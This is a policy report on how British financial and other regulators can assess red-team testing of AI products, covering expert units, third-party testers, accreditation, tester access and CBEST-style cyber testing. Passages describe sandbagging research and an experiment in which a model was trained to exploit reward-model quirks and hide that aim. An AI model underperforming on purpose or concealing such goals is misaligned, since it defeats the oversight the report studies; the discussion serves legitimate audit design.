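Geale and Mutton are right about harms that are frequent, easy to see and possible to put right, which probably account for most of what goes wrong with a helpline. Their critics' objections hold for the last two rows of the table and for some medical products, since compensation can't undo a fatal dose. For the middle rows, someone has to look closely before customers complain, but that person can often be a sector expert.

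When John Glen asked about firms whose models had changed since leaving the FCA's sandbox, Geale agreed that FCA staff must be able to interrogate what they see. That is different from reading code, but it still takes some technical knowledge.

### Borrowing people

AISI has the staff most obviously able to help. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no statutory powers or duties. A sector regulator can ask for its advice but cannot require it to test a product. Regulators can also use its published research and Inspect, its free software for running tests on AI models, which has been available to anyone since 2024. A supervisor with no experience would still have to choose the tests and interpret the results.

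AISI is also too small to examine products across whole industries. In Ofcom's worked example of a red-teaming exercise, the AI specialist alone spent 38 days. At that rate, 100 AISI specialists who each worked 220 days a year on nothing else could support about 580 exercises a year. The FCA supervises the conduct of about 35,500 firms, according to PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* (2026). AISI works mainly on the most advanced models, and a government worried about cyberattacks and dangerous weapons is unlikely to move its specialists to insurance chatbots. AISI could more realistically tell sector regulators which weaknesses it keeps finding in models that many firms use, as far as its agreements with developers allow.

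The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum brings together Ofcom, the FCA, the Information Commissioner's Office and the Competition and Markets Authority. Its members have worked together on how to audit algorithms, and Ofcom said a joint programme had strengthened its assessments of AI. From April 2024, the forum's AI and Digital Hub, a pilot planned to last a year, also gave informal advice to firms whose new products raised questions for more than one member.

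That service was for companies, not for supervisors who wanted a second opinion on a red-team report. Supervisors at the four members can talk to one another, but neither the MHRA nor the Bank of England belongs to the forum. Pooling helps most when members know different things. Ofcom, for example, could teach the FCA how testers use personas and learn from it how fraudsters work. But pooling will not give the forum many experienced attackers if none of the four members has many.

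Secondments need only an agreement between two employers. Ofcom uses secondments and placements to spread knowledge among its data specialists, and works with academic research groups. A red teamer seconded for six months could sit with supervisors while they read real files, which would probably teach them more than a course. But the red teamer then leaves, and may go back to a company that the regulator supervises or one that sells testing to its firms. The regulator can keep a secondee off particular cases, but if it has only one red teamer, it may then have nobody for its most important case.

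Technical partnerships raise a similar conflict. The FCA already uses expertise from Advai for AI Live Testing, and its AI Lab uses resources from Nvidia and Amazon Web Services, among others. These companies know things that the FCA could not easily learn alone. They also sell technology to the financial industry, so their advice on whether a bank should use less of it may be biased.

A central expert unit would make better use of scarce specialists, because most supervisors need a red teamer for only a few days at a time, to read a report and identify what it leaves out. Twenty specialists, each spending two days on a file, could give about 2,200 opinions a year. They would not know debt advice or cardiology, so they would have to work alongside sector staff. They would also need legal access to the files. Section 348 of the Financial Services and Markets Act restricts what the FCA can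 share about a firm without consent, with some exceptions.

The 2023 white paper promised some central functions, and Ofcom told MPs that a central government-led team was necessary. The functions Ofcom described were monitoring risks across sectors, looking ahead to new technology and managing international partnerships. They did not include advising the MHRA on an individual company's testing.

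Mills suggests that the FCA build its own unit instead, inside its AI Lab. The review says the FCA may need to evaluate models and systems independently, "rather than relying solely on firms' or providers' own assessments". The unit would stay small, work with developers and researchers, and publish what it learned, but it would not certify products. Mills wants it to concentrate on new kinds of model before firms depend on them. That would help the FCA prepare, but a supervisor might have to wait for help with a chatbot already in use. The FCA's board and executives decide which of the review's recommendations to adopt.

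### AI as the borrowed expert

Regulators may also try to get the missing skill from AI itself. The FCA has strong reasons to use AI for its own work as its workload grows. Financial Reporter's *FCA programme reveals 1% rise in fees and new AI authorisation tool* reported in March that the FCA was holding its budgeted headcount flat, while PYMNTS says it is preparing to supervise about 60,000 more businesses for money laundering. FCA (2026) says automation has cut the time needed to handle simpler cases from up to four hours to about six minutes. The FCA has also tested generative AI on application documents, in a closed system that did not affect real decisions.

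Mills recommends going much further, with what the review calls an agentic supervisory model. At present, a firm submits its evidence, a supervisor reads it, and the two exchange questions. Under the new model, AI agents would sort the submissions, test the evidence against the FCA's expectations, draft requests for missing information and log unresolved issues. Other agents would monitor complaints, prices and customer outcomes across many firms in near real time.

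People would still make the important decisions. Mills would let an agent prepare an action for a supervisor to authorise, but not act on its own while the supervisor watched. Firms would also have to send data in a consistent form, and agents would need identities, permissions and auditable records. Eventually a bank's agent might answer questions from the FCA's agent directly. Mills expects large firms to be ready sooner than small ones, and warns that closer monitoring could discourage innovation if the FCA reacts to every minor signal.

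An agent of this kind could help review the file on the bank's 300 failed attacks. It could check that the version tested is the version going live, find fixes that nobody retested, and group the attacks to show that they drew on only thirty ideas. A supervisor can verify each finding by opening the documents, so the agent's mistakes would do little damage.

Judging whether those thirty ideas were the right ones is harder. The agent would have to notice when a plausible plan misses the most important weakness, and the supervisor could not check that judgment by opening a document.

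A regulator could measure this ability by giving the model pairs of test plans and comparing its choices with those of experienced attackers. The regulator would learn little from a small trial. If the model agreed with the experts on 60 of 100 independent pairs, the 95% margin of error would be about ten percentage points either way, so the result would be barely distinguishable from guessing. The experts would probably sometimes disagree with one another, which is a reason to use more than one.

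A capable model might also do worse work than it could. Researchers have shown that language models can be prompted or trained to perform badly on chosen tasks and normally on others, which is known as sandbagging.

Those experiments do not show that a model reviewing a bank's file would hold back without being made to. But a supervisor who used a model because they could not do the review themselves would have no easy way to tell if it wrote "no significant gaps found" after searching less thoroughly than it could. Asking a second model would help less if it came from the same developer, and the Airlock's researchers had warned that one AI judging another may share its errors.

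Regulators can rely on AI more safely to find failures than to declare that none remain. With the bank's permission, the FCA could run an automated attacker against a copy of the assistant that contained only dummy accounts. If the attacker obtained a balance, anybody could check it against the account. If it obtained nothing, the FCA would have another clean result and would still not know whether the attack had been thorough enough.

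A regulator can also test its AI reviewer before trusting it. Staff could plant known gaps in old red-team files, such as a missing retest or a threat model that omits email, and count how many the reviewer finds. They could then present the same files once as a safety review and once as routine quality control, to see whether the description affects the reviewer's effort. A regulator would need about 490 graded items under each description to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one OpenAI found, at the usual 5% significance level. The FCA could probably assemble that many, but a small regulator would need to share the work with others.

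## Third-party testing firms: competence, payment and access

A regulator with no red teamers of its own can ask a bank to hire third-party testers. These are firms or institutes, separate from the developer and the deployer, that test AI systems or audit other people's tests. They could ease the regulator's shortage of skill, but somebody still has to judge whether they are competent. The bank also has an interest in a favorable report, and it normally chooses the tester, pays for the work and decides what the tester may see.

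### A market of uncertain quality

In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology counted 524 companies in Britain's AI assurance market. It put the market's 2024 value at about £1.01 billion and thinks this could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption come down. The sector employs an estimated 12,500 people, or about 24 per company.

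Probably very few of the 524 firms could attack a bank's chatbot well. DSIT says third-party firms make up a relatively small part of the market, and elsewhere in the roadmap it estimates that there are 161 UK-based assurance firms, presumably on a narrower definition. Assurance also includes bias audits, risk assessments and governance tools, which require different skills.

The roadmap calls the quality of AI assurance "currently unclear". Certificates of competence in AI assurance existed in September 2025, but DSIT found it hard to tell how good they were. None came from an organisation accredited by the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), which checks that testing and certifying bodies are competent and impartial. DSIT also cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm. That figure covers governance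 tools rather than red teams, but a bank that can't recognise a faulty tool may also fail to recognise a weak red team.

Testing firms told DSIT that they struggle to find staff who know machine learning, law and governance. The Alan Turing Institute's research for the roadmap found that firms mostly train AI auditors themselves, because outside courses are expensive and have little practical use. Firms that advertise similar services may therefore train their staff quite differently.

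### Certifying people first

The roadmap considers three ways to raise quality. An individual tester could earn a professional certificate or join a register. A firm could get a quality mark for one of its processes, such as its method of auditing for bias. Or UKAS could accredit the firm itself, after checking that it works competently, impartially and consistently.

DSIT prioritised assessing individuals over certifying processes or accrediting firms, mainly because it thought the market was too immature for the other two. Certifying a process could suggest a consensus on method that doesn't exist, and would make it harder for a firm to change the method as practice improved. It could also shut out small firms. Under the Common Criteria, a long-established scheme for security products, certification takes six months to a year on average, and many firms have opted out because of the cost.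 Accreditation needs standards to judge firms against, and AI assurance has few.

The same gap makes it hard to certify red teamers, because a certifier must first decide what a competent one can do. DSIT accepts this and thinks it would be premature to create a regulated profession now. It wants a code of ethics and a skills framework first, with AI auditing as a possible starting point for certification.

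Certifying individuals would also not change their employers' incentives, because an excellent tester can work for a firm whose partners soften the report. In *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025), ICAEW, the accountants' professional body, welcomed the roadmap's attention to independence. It noted that assurers can already apply ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work, but said there was debate about whether that is sufficient. ISAE 3000 can help an auditor plan the work and word a conclusion, but it contains no advice on how to attack a language model.

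### The consortium and the fund

The consortium meant to build the profession started work in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. BCS, the professional body for IT, leads it. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists UKAS, the standards body BSI, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, among the founding members. The consortium's first-year tasks include a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and a statement of what information different kinds of assurance require.

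No sector regulator is among the founding members, though BCS also mentions unnamed observers. Regulators have a good deal to contribute, because a certificate in AI auditing will be of limited use to the MHRA if its holders know nothing about patients. The trade association techUK, which leads the consortium's industry group, wrote at the launch that demand for assurance exists "but the profession to deliver it credibly does not yet" (*DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026)). The code, the framework and the information map were still in progress in late September, according to techUK's *One year on* (2026).

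The roadmap also promised an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund, with a first round of applications in spring 2026. Most of that money may already be committed. In January DSIT signed a four-year contract with NPL, worth £10.5 million before VAT, to run a Centre for AI Measurement (DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026)). NPL calls the centre a cornerstone of the fund, and ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future* describes it as part of the £11 million. If the fund pays for the whole contract, the centre will take about 95% of the £11 million. But in September techUK was still discussing what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications". Some of the centre's money may eventually reach testing firms, since the invitation to its November launch (NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*) mentions future funding opportunities.

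The centre could be more useful to regulators than the code of ethics. NPL plans to work on defining what a test measures, quantifying its uncertainty and making results comparable, and weaknesses in these areas make banks' attack success rates hard to compare. But the published contract targets require only three research outputs a year and three joint projects or industry events in total, and the centre could meet them without making any red team better at its job.

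### What the badges prove

A bank may try to reassure its supervisor with a certificate to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. A management system is the policies, responsibilities and reviews an organisation uses to control its work. To certify the bank, an auditor checks whether it has, for instance, a process for assessing AI risks and evidence that staff follow it.

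The certificate covers the bank's management system, so it doesn't show whether the debt assistant resists attack. The bank could have a sound procedure for commissioning red teams, follow it every time and still commission a poor one. UKAS accreditation adds a check on the certifier. UKAS says it confirms that a certification body is competent, impartial and consistent. Only the bank or its testers have examined the assistant itself.

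These certificates will probably become common. BSI (2025) announced in November that it was the first body UKAS had accredited to certify against the standard. Two months earlier, UKAS had listed BSI and six other certification bodies in its first group and said twelve more were applying. A supervisor can reasonably treat a certificate as evidence that the bank keeps orderly records and has named people responsible for AI, but it would be a mistake to accept one in place of the red-team report.

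In August 2026, CREST, a non-profit body that accredits cyber security firms, launched an accreditation for firms that test AI systems, called Security Testing of AI. Before that, according to Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers*, companies had no independent way to check whether a firm understood the AI systems it was testing. Tarre (2026), in *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms*, reports that CREST assesses a firm's technical expertise, methods, tools, quality controls and the evidence behind its conclusions. Applicants must also hold, or apply for, CREST's accreditation in ordinary penetration testing.

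The CREST standard has the right scope for a bank. It covers the whole system, including standing instructions, data sources, memory, connected tools and any other software that the model's output affects, so a tester who attacked only the licensed model would not be following it. But it is a standard for security testing, and the assistant's advice to pay the credit card before the rent is not a security flaw. An accredited firm might miss that problem unless the bank also hired a debt adviser.

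Supervisors also need to check which accreditation a firm holds. In July CREST had launched a different one, for AI-Enabled Penetration Testing, which concerns how a firm uses AI in its own work. A firm may deserve this accreditation without being particularly skilled at attacking a chatbot. *Ten firms earn first CREST accreditation for AI-enabled penetration testing* (Compare the Cloud) reports that the first holders included two British firms, Closed Door Security and JUMPSEC.

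In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research ranked specifications for top-tier AI red teaming as the second most cost-effective way to improve AI security. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells red teaming, and the paper discloses that Irregular could profit from the recommendations. Outside reviewers with no such interest checked the paper for bias. The recommendation still makes sense, because a buyer can't compare testers who each use their own definition of a thorough test.

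A practical exam would check competence more directly than a review of a firm's methods. The examiner could plant flaws, as a bank might to check its own red team, but would put them in a practice system that every firm tests. The exam would need many flaws to separate good firms from mediocre ones. Suppose a good firm finds 80% of flaws on average and a mediocre one finds 50%. With ten flaws and a pass mark of seven, the mediocre firm would pass about 17% of the time and the good one would fail about 12% of the time. With thirty flaws and a pass mark of twenty, those error rates fall to about 5% and 3%. This assumes that the flaws are equally hard to find and that finding one doesn't help with the next. The examiner would also have to replace the flaws regularly, or firms would learn them. NPL's new centre would be a natural place to build such a system.

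### What testers are allowed to see

Even a very good tester can miss a weakness that is invisible from outside. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish several kinds of access, of which these are the main ones:

| Access | What the tester gets | What it can add |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Prompts in, answers out | Failures that show up in the answers |
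| Grey-box | Some internal signals, such as the probability of each possible next word | How close the model came to a bad answer |
| White-box | The weights, which are the numbers that make up the trained model | Direct searches for weaknesses, and tests of what further training could bring out |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, design documents and the developer's own test results | Where a behaviour came from, and what the developer already knew |

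An Anthropic experiment shows how much the extra access can help. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to have a secret aim. It sought high ratings from reward models, which are programs that score a model's answers during training, by exploiting their supposed quirks. For example, it had learned that reward models rate recipes higher if they contain chocolate, so it added chocolate to dishes where it didn't belong. The researchers also trained it not to admit what it was doing.

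Four teams who didn't know the model's hidden aim then had three days to investigate it. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three discovered the aim. The fourth could only send prompts and read the answers, much as a customer would, and did not find it.

The experiment had only four teams. If access had made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the restricted team. The three successful teams had both the weights and the data, so their success doesn't show which mattered more. But there is good reason to think that access helped, because the training data included documents describing the quirks. A team that could search the data could find a strong clue that it was unlikely to get by talking to the model.

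A bank's testers are usually looking for more ordinary problems, such as whether a fraudster can obtain a stranger's balance. To find that out, they would learn more from dummy accounts and the bank's own code, both of which the bank can provide, than from the model's weights. The bank doesn't have the weights of a licensed model, so it can't provide them. If it runs an open-weight model on its own machines, its testers can examine the weights, though seldom the training data.

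A supervisor can therefore compare the testers' access with the bank's claim. Testers don't need access to the weights to check the claim "Our software never opens another customer's account". To check "The model has no hidden tendency to favour our own loans", they may need much more than a chat window. If a chat window was all they had, the bank should make a more limited claim.

Companies have some legitimate reasons for refusing access. DSIT notes that a firm may fear losing commercial secrets, or may hand over too much and create a security risk. Some firms don't keep the information in a form that anyone else could use. One technical remedy is a secure enclave, a protected computing environment where an auditor can test a model without taking a copy of it. AISI, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have piloted this. Enclaves won't help a bank's tester until developers offer them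 to customers' auditors as well as to a government institute.

Even AISI depends on developers' goodwill, and in September 2026 it briefly lost some of its access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, cite a Politico report that the White House had asked frontier laboratories to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days. A small British testing firm has much less influence over a Californian developer than the British government does.

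### How testers work with deployers

In February 2025, Singapore's AI Verify Foundation launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired testers with companies that put AI into products. DSIT cites the pilot as a way of turning emerging practice in technical testing into shared norms. The foundation's report, published that May, covers 17 deployers and 16 testers.

The testers first struggled to decide what to test. A general list of AI harms was a poor guide to what could go wrong in a particular hospital or bank, so they needed the deployer's staff to explain the work. Suitable test data seldom existed, so the teams often had to create their own. At a bank, for example, a debt adviser and a tester might work together to write fifty conversations with customers in arrears.

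The pilot's report also recommends testing the steps inside an application as well as its final answers. Suppose the debt assistant first searches the bank's policies and then writes a reply. If the search fetches last year's hardship policy, the reply may read well and match the document but still be wrong. A tester who can see the search results will find the cause in minutes, but without them may blame the model. The bank, as deployer, controls this access, so it can't attribute a refusal to the model's developer.

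The report's remaining advice is to use language models as graders with skill and caution, which agrees with what the MHRA's Airlock found. The report does not establish how good the testers were, because the companies had volunteered and the purpose was to learn how to test, not to rank the testers or find out what they had missed. A tester who has spent six weeks working closely with a friendly project team may also be slower to call its product unsafe. A supervisor should therefore want the deployer to explain the product but stay out of the room when the testers write their conclusions.

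### Who chooses, pays and edits

Payment can affect a report even if the testers don't lie. Suppose they rate a finding "critical" and the bank's project manager, who may hire them again next year, suggests "moderate". The testers can probably find an argument for the lower rating. A regulator that asks for the outside tester's original report, as the FDA does, would see a change made to the final version, but not one agreed by telephone before anyone wrote a draft.

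The bank could also hire several firms and submit only the report it likes best. If each firm has a 30% chance of missing a serious weakness, and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one of three firms misses it is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The supervisor would see one honest report that looks competent, and would not know that the other two exist. An easy remedy is to require the bank to notify its supervisor before each test, much as medical researchers register trials, and to account for every test later.

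Who chooses the tester probably matters more than who pays. The bank can pay for a firm that the regulator has chosen, as it often does for a skilled person review, and an experiment with pollution auditors in India supports taking the choice away from the company under inspection. The regulator then has to know which firms are competent, so a practical exam for testers would help.

Frontier developers have recently given some outsiders much more freedom. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

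OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These are improvements on a developer's own summary. METR had previously said that it took no payment from developers for its evaluations, although it accepted free model access and computing credits. It therefore has less to lose from an unwelcome finding than a paid consultancy does, but it could still lose its access. Anthropic likens the METR staff to resident bank examiners, but bank examiners work for the supervisor and have legal authority, whereas METR's staff are there because Anthropic agreed to it.

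A sector regulator is not a party to either arrangement, but it can read what the assessors publish. A finding that a model often conceals its mistakes would be a good reason to question every bank that uses the model. The regulator can also ask the developer which subjects it redacted, how much text it removed and whether it asked for a delay. Ofcom might obtain the missing passages with an information notice if they were relevant to an online safety duty. The FCA would find this harder and might have to rely on a skilled person's right to reasonable assistance from a bank's suppliers.

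Even an unredacted report would cover the developer's models and practices, not the bank's assistant. A report delayed by three months may also describe a model the bank has already replaced.

### Licensed verifiers and graded audits

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose that governments license private regulators. The government would set required outcomes, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents, and AI companies would have to buy oversight from a licensed firm of their choice. The firms would compete to find cheaper and better ways of achieving those outcomes. Public officials would supervise perhaps a dozen firms instead of thousands of products, which would suit a regulator with few AI specialists.

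The main objection is that companies would choose the most lenient verifier, and officials might not notice for years. Suppose one verifier oversees 50 assistants that each have a 1% chance of a disaster in a year, and a stricter one oversees 50 with half that risk. The lenient verifier has a 61% chance of a year without a disaster, compared with 78% for the strict one. Since officials would need a long time to tell the two apart by outcomes alone, they would have to examine the verifiers' methods, which would require some of the expertise that the scheme was meant to make unnecessary.

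SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, offered developers a strong incentive to join such a scheme voluntarily. The state would designate private bodies to certify AI systems, and a certified developer could use the certificate as a defence if sued over an injury or damage to property. But if the certifier had missed the danger, the injured person might get nothing, and the developer would have less reason to look for problems that the certifier hadn't asked about.

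Graded audits would make it clearer how much an auditor had checked. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. The lowest is close to the limited outside testing that developers already arranged when the paper appeared, and the highest would give enough confidence to support an international treaty. A sector regulator could set similar levels, accepting a light audit for a chatbot that gives out opening hours but requiring one with access to logs, code and staff for an assistant that moves money.

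However, a high audit level would mean that the auditors had good grounds for their conclusions, even if they had found serious flaws in the product. Readers with no AI background are the most likely to mistake the level for a safety rating, so any certificate would have to state the findings alongside it. Deep audits are also expensive, and Brundage and colleagues designed their levels for a few leading developers, not for a small lender with a licensed model.

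Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose a British version. AISI would help set the requirements for firms that test AI in sensitive settings, especially critical national infrastructure, and UKAS would certify the firms that met them. Government departments could then choose from a list of approved suppliers, and private buyers could treat the certificate as a mark of quality. Every sector could use requirements written with the help of the country's best public expertise.

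They acknowledge that ministers would have to widen AISI's remit, and warn against overstretching its technical staff. It would also be difficult for AISI to help British testing firms win business while setting the standard those firms must meet. A bank supervisor would welcome a demanding exam that half the applicants failed, but a government that wants the industry to grow eighteenfold would not.

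## How bank supervisors judge cyber red teaming

Since 2014, British financial supervisors have overseen a kind of red teaming that few of them could do themselves. In a CBEST test, hired hackers spend weeks trying to break into a major bank's live systems, guided by intelligence about real attackers. Almost nobody at the bank knows about the test. Cyber red teaming of this kind, overseen by the firm's supervisor, is called threat-led penetration testing. The EU now requires its most important banks to undergo very similar tests. These tests are the closest precedent for a supervisor who has to judge a red-team report on a chatbot.

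According to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, each regulatory team includes cyber specialists as well as ordinary supervisors. CBEST shows that a few specialists can cover many tests when somebody has already vetted the testers and the supervisor takes part from the start. Because it relies on those specialists, it can't show that people without technical knowledge can judge red teaming alone.

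### A CBEST test step by step

A test begins with a letter from the regulator. The PRA and FCA may choose a bank during their normal supervisory cycle or after an incident, and a bank can also ask for a test. The process takes nine to twelve months on average, according to the Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide*.

The regulator starts by naming the bank's "important business services", such as payments, whose failure could cause intolerable harm to customers or threaten the bank or the financial system. The bank proposes a list of the computer systems behind each service and explains its choice. They then agree on what the attackers will try to do, such as altering payment instructions. Most of this is ordinary supervisory judgement, since a bank supervisor knows which services matter. But a cyber specialist is more likely than a supervisor to notice that the bank has left an old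 but well-connected server off the list.

Only a small Control Group inside the bank knows about the test. If the bank's security staff knew, they would watch their screens more closely than usual, and the attackers would learn little about the bank's everyday defenses. The group usually includes no more than one expert for each system under attack, and the regulator must approve anyone who joins later. Its members refer to the test by a code name and can halt the attack if it threatens real damage.

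The bank then hires two suppliers, one to gather intelligence and one to attack. Both need CBEST accreditation from the Bank of England and membership of CREST. CREST examines the people who lead this work, holds its members to a code of conduct and handles complaints about them. The Bank of England has assessed the exams and added requirements for finance to CREST's standards for firms. These checks mean that the supervisor of a particular test doesn't have to assess the attackers' skill. The bank must still say so if it suspects that a supplier is using underqualified staff.

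The intelligence team spends about ten weeks studying the bank as a criminal would, looking for exposed servers, leaked documents and other useful information. It then writes attack scenarios based on what real groups have done. The teams must always consider a malicious employee and a compromised supplier. The regulator receives the reports at least a week before a three-hour workshop, and the team must take the regulator's comments into account before the reports become final. Each step of the attack plan has to trace back to a scenario, and each scenario to an important service. A supervisor with no hacking experience can follow that chain and notice a missing link, but may not know whether a capable group would use the techniques in the plan.

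The testing phase lasts about 14 weeks, including planning and review. The attackers go after agreed targets, called flags, and usually update the bank and the regulator every week. If they get stuck, the Control Group can give them a "leg-up", such as a working login. Without this help, they might spend the whole test outside a strong outer defence, and nobody would learn what an intruder could do behind it. The regulator has to agree to each leg-up, and the report has to record it.

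A draft report usually follows within two weeks. The attackers also assess how well the bank detected and responded to them, and the bank cannot vet that assessment before the regulator sees it. However, the bank removes server names, command lines and other technical evidence from the main report before sharing it, so the regulator relies on certified testers for the technical detail instead of checking the raw logs. At a review workshop, the regulator checks that the attack covered the agreed scope. The attackers explain how far they got and what else they could have done with more time and money.

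CBEST has no pass mark. The bank drafts a repair plan, the regulator comments on it, and supervisors track the repairs for six to twelve months or longer. Supervisors need some technical help to judge whether a repair will work, but they have plenty of experience making banks finish what they have planned.

The bank hires both suppliers, so the arrangement has the usual conflict of interest. Standard contract terms let the regulator see every draft on request. The suppliers must tell the regulator if the bank puts pressure on them, warns its security staff about the test or keeps a weak system out of scope. The weekly updates probably also help, since it's harder to play down a break-in that the regulator heard about the day it happened.

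CREST has now used its experience to write its own framework for financial firms. Healy (2026), in *CREST publishes guidance on Threat-Led Penetration Testing for Financial Services*, explains that people overseeing a test can use the framework to check whether the test covered the agreed scope, involved qualified people, used credible intelligence and produced the necessary reports. A non-specialist can check all of this from documents except whether the intelligence was credible.

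### What the latest tests found

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* (2025) reports the latest published results, from 13 tests of banks, insurers, asset managers and market infrastructure firms. It counts 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per test. Testers exploited unpatched systems, weak passwords and administrator accounts with too many privileges. They found login details in spreadsheets and shared folders. Some helpdesks did little or nothing to check who was calling. Some firms had poorly tuned alarms, or networks that let an intruder move too easily from one system to another.

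The regulators do not publish how many firms had each weakness or how many tactics failed. Readers therefore can't calculate a success rate from the 469 successes, and next year's total could rise simply because the testers tried more tactics.

The firms also scored their own ability to gather and use intelligence about attackers, and their scores exceeded the targets in every area. An outside supplier challenges these scores, and they measure a different skill from keeping attackers out. But a supervisor who had seen only the scores would have had a much more favorable view of the firms than one who had also seen the attacks.

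CBEST finds real weaknesses in live firms, but it is harder to tell whether it makes them safer. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* reports that firms left systems unpatched even though the flaws were publicly known. That is disappointing eleven years after CBEST began. It may mean that banks repair what the testers found and neglect everything else. The regulators warn that quick fixes often leave the underlying problem in place. The unpatched systems may also mean only that any large company has an unpatched server somewhere that good attackers will find.

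The published findings are anonymous, so outsiders can't compare a bank's first test with its second. The regulators could publish the share of weaknesses from earlier tests that a new team could still exploit, without naming any bank. That figure would be much better evidence than another list of common weaknesses.

### The European version

The European Central Bank (ECB) published its own framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018. Some countries, including Denmark from 2019, used it for voluntary tests. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law on financial firms' technology that has applied since January 2025, made such tests compulsory for certain firms. The ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025) explains that the law sets out what a test must achieve, and TIBER-EU is a non-binding method for achieving it. By June 2026, authorities had told about 80 banking groups that they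 must take part, according to Eurofi's *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026).

The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025). They differ from CBEST in several ways:

| | CBEST | Tests under DORA |
|---|---|---|
| Who must test | Firms that the PRA and FCA select | Systemically important banks, central counterparties, securities depositories, and the largest payment firms, trading venues and insurers, unless the authority exempts them |
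| How often | When the supervisory cycle or an incident calls for it | At least every three years, unless the authority changes the interval |
| Length | About 14 weeks for the testing phase, including planning and review | At least 12 weeks of active attack |
| Testers' experience | Accredited firm with staff who have passed CREST exams | A manager with five years' experience, two testers with two years each, and five references |
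| In-house testers | No | Yes, with approval, but outsiders must do every third test |
| Formal result | Repair plan | Repair plan and attestation |

The intelligence team must always come from outside. The largest banks, which the ECB supervises directly, cannot use in-house attackers, under the rule reproduced in Cyberday's *Article 26*. Other firms can use in-house attackers only if they have worked for the firm, or for a technology company in the same group, for at least a year. A team that mixes insiders and outsiders counts as in-house, so a bank can't satisfy the rule by adding one consultant to its own team.

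European authorities make more decisions themselves than British ones do. They must approve the scope, the intelligence report and the attack plan, whereas a British bank formally accepts the intelligence report and attack plan after hearing the regulator's comments. A European bank must also show the authority that its testers meet the requirements before it hires them. Anyone can check a CV for five years of experience, but that doesn't show how good the tester is. An exam tests skill more directly, as long as the syllabus keeps up with attackers' methods.

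Each test has a manager at the authority and at least one alternate. The Commission wants these managers to be skilled enough to challenge the testers' proposals. It also strongly encourages authorities not to let them supervise the bank during the test, partly so that the bank treats the exercise as a chance to learn. Afterwards, the test managers help the bank's supervisors interpret the findings. Respondents to the FCA's proposal for AI Live Testing asked for a similar separation between testing and supervision.

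At the end, the authority issues an attestation that the test followed the rules. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) aims for mutual recognition, so that a bank operating in six countries doesn't have to go through six similar tests. If a bank breaks the rules, the ECB can stop the test, order a new one or, in exceptional cases, withhold the attestation. The attestation doesn't mean that the bank is secure, and a bank whose defences failed at every stage could still receive one if the test was sound.

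### Cost, scarcity and gaps between tests

The smallest permitted European team of outside attackers, three people working full-time for 12 weeks, would spend 180 working days on a test. That is more than the 143 days in Ofcom's worked example of an entire chatbot exercise, and it excludes the intelligence team, the Control Group and the repairs. If all 80 banking groups test once every three years, about 27 tests must start each year.

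The Commission expects some firms won't find enough qualified suppliers. A firm that can prove the shortage may hire people who miss one of the requirements, if it deals with the extra risk and the authority agrees. This lets testing continue but lowers the standard where experts are scarcest. In Britain, the Bank of England strongly encourages firms to use a different supplier each time, and says regulators will look more closely at those that don't. A new team brings new methods and has less of a relationship with the firm to protect, but a firm can rotate only if several good suppliers are available.

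Attackers' tools can change considerably in the three years between tests, and even during a single test. A European bank that used every deadline could take about 60 weeks to get from the first letter to the repair plan, even if the authority read every document instantly. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA findings on frontier AI and cyber resilience* (2026) summarises an FCA review of firms' experience with advanced AI models, which found that the discovery of weaknesses was speeding up faster than firms could respond. More frequent tests would help less if banks were still fixing the weaknesses found in the last one.

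British regulators introduced a companion scheme, STAR-FS, in 2024 to bring this kind of testing to more firms, but a bank that has finished a CBEST test still has to manage its own security until the next one.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, argue that AI red teaming should become a specialised branch of cyber red teaming. Attackers take the easiest route, whether through the model or the software around it, but the two professions have mostly worked apart. In the literature they discuss, none of the 69 papers on cyber red teaming described an attack on an AI component, and none of the 99 papers on AI red teaming reported a stage for agreeing terms before the attack. Others object that forcing AI into the structure of cyber security could hold the field back while it is changing quickly. Cyber red teaming is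 a good model for testing the account security of the bank's debt assistant, but a poor one for testing its debt advice.

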